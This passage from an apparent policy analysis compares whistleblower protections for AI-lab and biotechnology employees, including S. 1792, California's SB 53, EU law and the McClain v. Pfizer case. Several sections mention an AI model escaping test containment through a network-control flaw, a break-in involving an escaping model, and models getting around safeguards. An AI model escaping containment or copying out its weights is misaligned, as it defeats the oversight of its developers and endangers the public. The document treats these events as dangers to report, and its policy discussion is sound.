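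An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill borrows its rules of proof from the airline whistleblower law. She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The same rules apply under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and in a 2024 case under that law the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

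The bill allows six years for a lawsuit, but an employee cannot sue unless she has first complained to the department, and the airline rules give her only 90 days to do so. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might miss her chance to sue.

An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, and the bill specifically bars agreements that force employees into arbitration (a private hearing whose results often stay confidential) before they can use the law.

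PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists S. 1792 as still in committee, and congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) reports that the House version, which Obernolte introduced, also went to committee. Like the other unfinished bills, both will lapse in January 2027.

### Other federal proposals

Grassley and Coons also tried a faster route on 24 June 2026, when they submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already names independent contractors, so this may not add much. The Congressional Record (2026) shows the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later but it was not yet part of the bill. Senators submitted more than 200 other amendments that day. The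 defence bill apparently remained open to additions in the autumn, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) asked Congress to include limits on military AI.

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office argued that the federal government could implement such protections better than the states could. Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 stronger.

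None of these proposals has moved quickly. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### California's SB 53 and European law

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They may report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. The threshold for catastrophic risk is the same as in the federal bills (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their response.

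*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A salesperson or office manager who overheard something alarming would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, as would most engineers, unless their work includes safety.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive covers many more people than the American laws do, including contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, job applicants and colleagues who help a whistleblower. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive can also protect people who go public if officials fail to act in time or the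 danger is imminent.

The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025, several months before these protections applied. Anyone in the world can use it, but an engineer in San Francisco could not count on a European directive to protect her job.

### One engineer's warning under each law

Suppose an engineer in California finds a flaw in the network controls around a model undergoing security tests, and believes the model could use it to escape onto the internet. No one has broken the law, and nobody outside the company knows about the test. She tells her manager, who does nothing. A month later she tells a federal agency, and the company fires her. Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar question about the Hugging Face break-in and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

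| Law or proposal | Would it protect her? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | No, unless she reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law | In force |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Only if the company is publicly traded and her report concerned investors | In force |
| Federal contractor law | Possibly, if the company has a federal contract | In force |
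| New York's labour law | Probably, but only if she worked there | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Only if her job includes handling such risks and the harm could be catastrophic | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably, but only if she worked in the EU | Applied to AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, because the company had failed to respond | Bill, not passed |
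| Defence bill amendment | As under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Submitted in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Uncertain | Discussion draft |

The EU more easily protects an employee who reports that her company is ignoring a known flaw in its network controls, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Ignoring the flaw could break that law, so she would be reporting a violation. European law would not need a separate rule to protect employees who report dangers that break no law.

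Under SB 53's danger clause, an engineer's protection depends on how much damage she could foresee. No one has reported 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from the Hugging Face break-in, so an engineer who had predicted exactly what happened might not have been protected. She would have a stronger claim if her company had promised in its published safety framework to contain models during tests, because SB 53 can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. Employees can therefore safely report more when their company's framework is more specific.

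Under the federal bill, if the company had fired her the day after she told her manager, it could have argued that it had not yet failed to respond. The clause on security lapses might still help her. If the escaping model could copy its weights to an outside computer, a thief could obtain them there, and she could report that possibility without waiting for the company to respond.

Congress could also make an employee's case easier by regulating the danger she reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wanted to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). If the law required companies to contain their models, an employee's warning about poor containment could count as a report of illegal conduct, which many existing laws cover.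 But legislators can't write such requirements for dangers they haven't thought of, and insiders' warnings are most useful when they reveal such dangers.

### Changes that reformers want

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support S. 1792 but propose about a dozen changes. They would delete the words about failing to "appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that these words would require an employee to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and would let the company cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. The burden is lighter than they suggest, because the employee need only reasonably believe that the response was inadequate. But deleting the words would also protect an employee's first report, made before the company has had time to respond.

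Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, so its researchers would have no claim against Anthropic if the company punished them for reporting a danger. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress closed a similar gap in 2010, when it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to subsidiaries of listed companies. The Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

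Another weak point is that courts have not settled whether unvested shares count toward back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay were out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $560,000 if a court counted only her salary, and $1.1 million if it counted the equity too. The people with the most equity are often the most senior, and so the best informed, which is a good reason for the statute to settle whether shares count.

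Many AI researchers are foreigners whose right to stay in the United States depends on their employer. A company could end the visa sponsorship of a worker who reported a risk, and she might have to leave the country before the Labor Department finished investigating her complaint. Gitau and colleagues would treat ending the sponsorship as retaliation. They would also let an employee who made a credible case keep working in the country for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. This may be the hardest change to pass, because it would bring immigration into a bill that has so far had support from both parties.

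S. 1792 would stop a company from enforcing a contract against somebody who had made a protected report, but not from asking its staff to sign a frightening agreement. An employee who believed the agreement was valid might never report anything. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a rule against impeding people who want to contact it, and has used the rule against contracts that might discourage such contact. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI. Such a rule would address OpenAI's 2024 exit papers more directly than anything now in the bill.

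Some of the other proposals would increase the penalties for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, and prison sentences for individuals who deliberately retaliate. If a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the company could show otherwise. The bill would also protect employees who report violations of state AI laws or refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

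They also want employees to be able to seek a court order keeping them in their jobs while a case continues. A court could act faster than the Labor Department. Under the airline rules that S. 1792 borrows, the department can already order temporary reinstatement when it finds reasonable cause, but only after an investigation that often takes longer than the 60 days the law allows.

Gitau and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if she had reported a danger and nobody had acted within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that official channels would be useless or lead to retaliation. The protection would not cover classified information. They acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States, although European law has a similar rule.

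### Leaks, mistaken alarms and workplace disputes

Companies have good reason to worry about what an employee might reveal, because a warning about a model may include information that would be useful to a competitor or a hacker, such as test results, source code or a description of how the model got around its safeguards. S. 1792 limits this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the public. Even so, it would let an employee send sensitive material to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices are not equally secure. A designated agency with secure systems would be a safer place for technical details, and Congress could still learn that a danger existed.

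The bill may also fail to protect whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets, because it covers only a "lawful act." A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the engineer attached confidential test results to a warning about a danger that broke no law, her company might argue that she had acted unlawfully and lost her protection. Congress could solve this by extending the 2016 law to reports of substantial and specific dangers. Protecting public disclosures would be riskier, since nobody can recall a technical document from the internet. Congress could protect employees who tell the public what the danger is but withhold details that would help an attacker.

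Some reports will be mistaken, because an engineer may not know that another team has already fixed the fault, and researchers disagree about which model behaviour is dangerous. But spending time on a mistaken report is usually much less serious than missing a correct one. If an agency received 100 reports a year and spent two working days on each, it would need about one full-time employee. The work could grow quickly if the reporting channel attracted people with a grievance or an obsession. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than half of them.

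Employees may also use reports to gain leverage in a dispute. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a danger and then call her dismissal retaliation. The 90-day presumption would make this more tempting, although the company could rebut it with critical performance reviews written before the report. The airline rules allow the Labor Department to make a person who complains in bad faith pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which would hardly deter a well-paid engineer. Requiring employees to show that they reasonably believed in the danger is a better safeguard.

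The same problem can affect companies that have done nothing wrong. If OpenAI's account of the January 2026 dismissal is accurate, the company had to choose between ignoring a discrimination complaint and appearing to punish a critic. Under S. 1792 it could defend itself by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. The bill places more of the risk of a mistaken verdict on the company, which has the records and can withstand such a verdict better than an employee can.

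### Rewards, anonymous channels and legal funds

S. 1792 offers compensation but no reward. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a person whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties for breaking securities law can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money. If Congress added the same scheme to the FRONTIER Act, an employee who reported a violation that led to a $30 million fine could receive $3 million to $9 million. That is more than Kokotajlo stood to lose, so it might persuade senior people to come forward.

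A reward of this kind would not help the engineer in the example, because a danger that breaks no law produces no fine to share. It could also encourage an employee to wait until a small violation had grown into one with a larger fine. A government fund could instead pay for useful warnings about dangers that break no law, but officials would have to decide how much a warning was worth when the disaster never happened.

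Anonymous channels cost less and can prevent retaliation instead of compensating for it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helped write the proposals for S. 1792, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions without giving their names or revealing confidential information. This could stop some mistaken alarms early, because an expert might explain that the behaviour an insider noticed is harmless.

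Anonymity protects a whistleblower less when few people have access to the information she reports. If only six engineers worked on a test, the company could probably guess who had reported it. It might then punish her while denying that it knew, and she would have trouble proving that her report was the reason. An anonymous whistleblower is also harder to question, so an agency may need a secure way to write back to her.

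Finally, a whistleblower needs money before she wins her case. Under S. 1792, she would recover her legal costs only if she won, and she might have to wait 180 days before she could sue. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers defence grants and connects insiders with lawyers, some of whom work for free. A lawyer is most useful before the first report, when the whistleblower can still choose a recipient the law covers and leave out documents that could make her lose the law's protection.

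## Protecting employees who report biotechnology risks

In November 2004 Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at the drug company Pfizer, complained to the US government that the company was punishing her for raising safety concerns. The government rejected her complaint, but she won in court under the laws of Connecticut, where she worked, in a case that lasted until December 2012. A biologist with the same complaint in another state might have had no legal case.

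### McClain against Pfizer

McClain did vaccine research at Pfizer's laboratories in Groton. According to Judge Bryant (2010) in *McClain v. Pfizer, Inc*, she reported that she and her supervisor became ill in September 2002 after smelling something foul from a laminar hood, a workbench with its own airflow that keeps microbes out of cell cultures. A repair technician and some cleaners later had the same symptoms. Pfizer changed the filters and replaced the hood twice, but the smell lasted until August 2003.

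That autumn McClain learned that a colleague had been using lentivirus materials on an open bench where McClain did office work without gloves. Lentiviruses, a group that includes HIV, can carry new genes into cells. Pfizer said this one lacked the genes to copy itself, and that staff had washed the cells free of live virus before bringing them into her laboratory.

McClain received a poor performance review in January 2004, which she considered retaliation, and went on medical leave the next month. Her illness eventually paralysed her up to twelve times a month. A doctor cleared her to return in June, but she wanted assurances about safety first. Pfizer stopped her pay in October and dismissed her in May 2005, two days after she asked for information about the viruses in her laboratory. The company said she had abandoned her job.

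McClain had taken her complaint to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA dismissed it after a year. In March 2006 it rejected her appeal, saying she had refused to return despite Pfizer's "substantial efforts", and told her she had no further recourse. OSHA also could not substantiate the hazards, according to The Day's *Appeals court backs scientist in Pfizer retaliation case*. McClain said OSHA's staff lacked the expertise to judge dangers at the molecular level.

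In April 2010 a federal jury awarded McClain $1.37 million under two Connecticut statutes. One forbids employers to punish people for reporting a suspected violation of law to a public body. The other, which has few equivalents elsewhere, gives private employees the same free-speech rights that public employees have against the government, as long as they speak about a matter of public concern. Pfizer argued that a bad smell and badly placed desks were personal matters. Judge Eginton replied in *McClain v. Pfizer Inc* (2011) that workplace safety concerns the public even when the person complaining has a stake in it. Legal fees and punitive damages brought the total to about $2.3 million, which an appeals court upheld.

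The jury did not decide what had made McClain ill because Bryant had removed that claim before the trial, when the evidence did not go beyond "mere speculation". Doctors had suggested causes as different as a tick-borne infection, a potassium disorder and a psychological condition. One specialist wrote that no standard test could detect an engineered virus, so McClain needed its genetic details from Pfizer. McClain (2012) recalls in *Journey from Labroom to Courtroom* that OSHA let the company's trade secrets override her right to full exposure records. Pfizer said it had no such records because it had never exposed her to a hazard.

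The evidence of retaliation was not overwhelming. CBS News thought a key email seemed to show Pfizer's executives improving safety methodically, if slowly, and Eginton found the two sides' evidence on one central question about equally strong. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory was dangerous, though it is better evidence that a retaliation law can work when nobody can prove that the danger caused any harm.

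### Workplace and chemicals law

In McClain's case, OSHA applied section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which protects employees who complain about safety to their employer or to OSHA. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2019) lists a 30-day deadline for reporting retaliation. McClain filed 29 days after the letter that put her on unpaid leave.

Employees cannot sue under section 11(c) themselves. The labor secretary may sue for them, and Judge Nardacci (2024) considered one such case, against an eye clinic, in *Memorandum-Decision and Order*. If the department declines to sue, the federal claim ends. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an employee go to court after 180 days. Section 11(c) covers dangers to workers, and the department's regulations exclude complaints that concern only the safety of the general public.

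OSHA has few rules on biological hazards that an employee can cite. The day after the verdict, its head, David Michaels, conceded "many gaps" in its standards and mentioned new biological materials and nanomaterials (Pollack and Wilson, 2010). California has gone further and, since 2009, has required laboratories that handle airborne pathogens to follow a biosafety plan.

The Toxic Substances Control Act gives workers who make nanomaterials a second federal protection. Its employee clause, reproduced in OSHA's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, covers people who start, testify in or assist a proceeding under the Act. OSHA's *Filing Whistleblower Complaints under the Toxic Substances Control Act* adds that they may give the EPA information about a violation, or refuse work they reasonably believe is unsafe. The Labor Department can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay and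 damages, but here too they have only 30 days to file a complaint.

This clause is more useful because the Act also requires companies to tell the EPA promptly when they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk. A technician whose employer hid a study in which its nanotubes scarred rats' lungs could report the concealment as a violation. She would not have this protection if the nanotubes were intended for a drug or a cosmetic, because the Act excludes those products. No similar duty covers all laboratories that work with pathogens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception covers "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins.

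### Rules that come with federal money

Scientists whose employers receive federal grants are better protected. The law that protects employees of federal contractors also covers these scientists, even when they report a substantial and specific danger that breaks no rule, and it gives them three years to file a complaint.

President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, May 2025) added a less direct protection. It aims to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The order does not mention whistleblowers, and its "reporting mechanism" is for institutions to declare their research. But it makes grant recipients agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act. That Act lets private citizens sue organisations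 that obtain federal money by deception and keep a share of what the government recovers. It also bans retaliation. A scientist who knew that her university had falsely certified its research could therefore bring a case, and the university could not lawfully dismiss her for it.

Such cases are hard to win. Brook Jackson, who helped run a trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for a contractor, lost her job shortly after calling the Food and Drug Administration about breaches of the trial's rules. A court in Texas dismissed her fraud claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pfizer Defeats Whistleblower Suit Over Covid-19 Clinical Trial* (2023). The contractor said the government had known of the allegations for years and authorised the vaccine anyway. The new grant terms are meant to make that defence harder to use, but the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government cannot make a rule material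 just by calling it material.

The policy that carries out the order, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), has no protection for employees either. Scientists must stop work and notify the funding agency within 24 hours if their research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the government may hold a scientist's violation against the whole institution. These penalties encourage people to report their own accidents promptly but discourage them from reporting a colleague's past violation, which could cost everyone at the institution their grants.

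### Who falls between the rules

| Protection | What an employee can report | Time to complain | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety law, section 11(c) | Dangers to people at work | 30 days | Anyone worried only about the public |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Violations involving industrial chemicals, including nanomaterials | 30 days | Staff working on drugs, food, cosmetics or pesticides |
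| Federal grant and contractor law | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers | 3 years | Employees of organisations without federal money |
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the government | 3 years | The same, in most cases |
| Connecticut's two statutes | Suspected violations, or matters of public concern | 90 days under the first | People who work in other states |

Suppose a start-up with only private investors alters a bird virus so that it spreads between mammals, to test a vaccine. The virus is not a select agent, and the work is legal. One of the company's virologists believes the exhaust filters are faulty and the virus could escape into the town. She warns a state health official, and the company dismisses her.

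She has no claim under the grant rules or the Toxic Substances Control Act. Workplace safety law would help her only if she had also complained that the filters endangered her colleagues, so she would have needed legal advice before she spoke. Any other protection depends on her state. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *Court of Appeals affirms $1.37 million verdict for Connecticut whistleblower* (2013) described New York's law as putting up "hurdles as large as Mount Everest". New York broadened its law in 2022 and would now probably protect her, but many states still cover only reports of illegal conduct.

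The May 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal money and to propose any legislation it needed. The July 2026 policy, issued more than eight months after that deadline, stated that stopping all such research would require a new statute and left an interagency group to explore the options. For now, the policy only "strongly" encourages private laboratories to adopt equivalent oversight. But institutions that take federal money must also declare risky projects funded by others, so a university employee could report an undeclared company-funded experiment as a violation.

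### Confidential reporting and protected channels

Pilots have had a safer way to report mistakes since 1976. They send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the accounts with the aviation regulator. The scheme works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the scheme does not cover crimes or accidents.

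In 2015 a federal advisory panel on dangerous pathogens recommended a voluntary, anonymous and non-punitive reporting system for research laboratories. If several laboratories reported faulty hoods of the same make, for example, experts could warn the others. The July 2026 policy does not create such a system.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in biology than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, but perhaps three laboratories work on a particular virus, so a report that names the virus would nearly identify the laboratory. The system would also do little for an employee whose managers had knowingly ignored a danger, because she needs someone who can order them to act. Canada takes a firmer approach, requiring both private and public laboratories to have a licence for work with most human pathogens. They must also report accidents that expose staff, so an employee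 who reveals a concealed accident is reporting a breach of the law.

American laboratories that handle select agents must give staff the contact details of a federal hotline where they can report safety and security concerns anonymously. Congress could extend this requirement to every laboratory that alters pathogens, including those at start-ups. It would still need to forbid companies from dismissing employees they suspect of calling the hotline.

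Senator Rand Paul's bill would create a research security board that could pause a federally funded experiment or require changes to it, according to Policy Soup's *Risky Research Review Act*, so a warning that reached the board could have an immediate effect. A Senate committee approved the bill without amendment, and it went to the full Senate in September 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Risky Research Review Act*, 2025). Like the other unfinished bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless enacted.

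### How biology differs from AI

A warning about a pathogen can itself be dangerous, because a few paragraphs explaining which mutations made a virus airborne might be enough to help an attacker. A description of how to get around an AI model's safeguards carries a similar risk, but a developer can sometimes fix that fault within days, while protecting people from a new virus may take a vaccine. A biologist can usually report a failed filter or an unreviewed project without describing the method, so sending technical details only to a secure agency would work as well here as for AI.

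Secrecy rules can also keep people from reporting dangers. The July 2026 policy suggests non-disclosure agreements for members of institutional review committees but does not state that they may still report dangers to the authorities.

An infection is also harder to trace than a computer intrusion. OpenAI could reconstruct its agents' actions from activity records, sometimes months later. A virus may not cause symptoms until weeks after exposure, the symptoms may resemble those of a common illness, and the worker may have caught it outside the laboratory. It would help to store blood samples from workers before they begin the work, and to give their doctors the right to see a virus's genetic sequence in confidence. McClain's specialist asked for that information in July 2006, more than two years after McClain fell ill.

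Biologists have an advantage over AI engineers because many of their employers already have safety committees. The National Institutes of Health guidelines require a biosafety committee that includes at least two people from outside the institution. The July 2026 policy adds a review body of at least five experts, without conflicts of interest, at institutions that may do risky research with federal money. Such a committee can understand a technical warning and inspect the laboratory the same day. But the institution appoints the members. McClain served on a safety committee at Pfizer and still didn't get the answers she wanted, so committees are most useful when employees can also appeal to a higher authority.

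### One statute for both fields

Because AI and biology already overlap, separate laws could protect some employees who report a danger but not others. If an AI company's model designed a dangerous virus, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably protect an engineer who reported it. A technician at the private laboratory that then made the virus might have no protection unless she could argue that the danger came from AI. The July 2026 policy has a similar boundary, since it generally does not prohibit research that stays on a computer.

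Because Congress protects one group of workers at a time, OSHA enforces more than twenty whistleblower laws, including separate ones for pipelines, drinking water, shipping containers and seamen. Workers in a new technology have no protection until Congress passes a law that covers them, and employees may miss the deadline for filing a complaint because they do not know which law applies.

A single statute for all technologies would protect anyone who reasonably reported a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That standard may suit laboratories better than AI companies, because a faulty filter is easier to demonstrate than a model's tendency to escape. The statute would also cover workers who make cosmetics with nanomaterials.

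The main objection is political, because a bill that covers AI companies can attract support from both parties, while one that covers every employer in the country would also face opposition from every industry. Congress could reduce that opposition by limiting the statute to AI developers, laboratories that alter pathogens and makers of nanomaterials, but it would then have to amend the list to cover the next technology.

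The other objection to a common statute is that no single agency could judge every warning. OSHA struggled with a virologist's question in McClain's case and would be no better at assessing an AI model. But the statute could separate judging the warning from handling the retaliation claim, as the Toxic Substances Control Act already does by leaving the chemical to the EPA and the dismissal to the Labor Department. Reports about pathogens could go to health officials and reports about models to the government's AI testers. The Labor Department and the courts could then apply one deadline and one standard of proof to all the retaliation claims.
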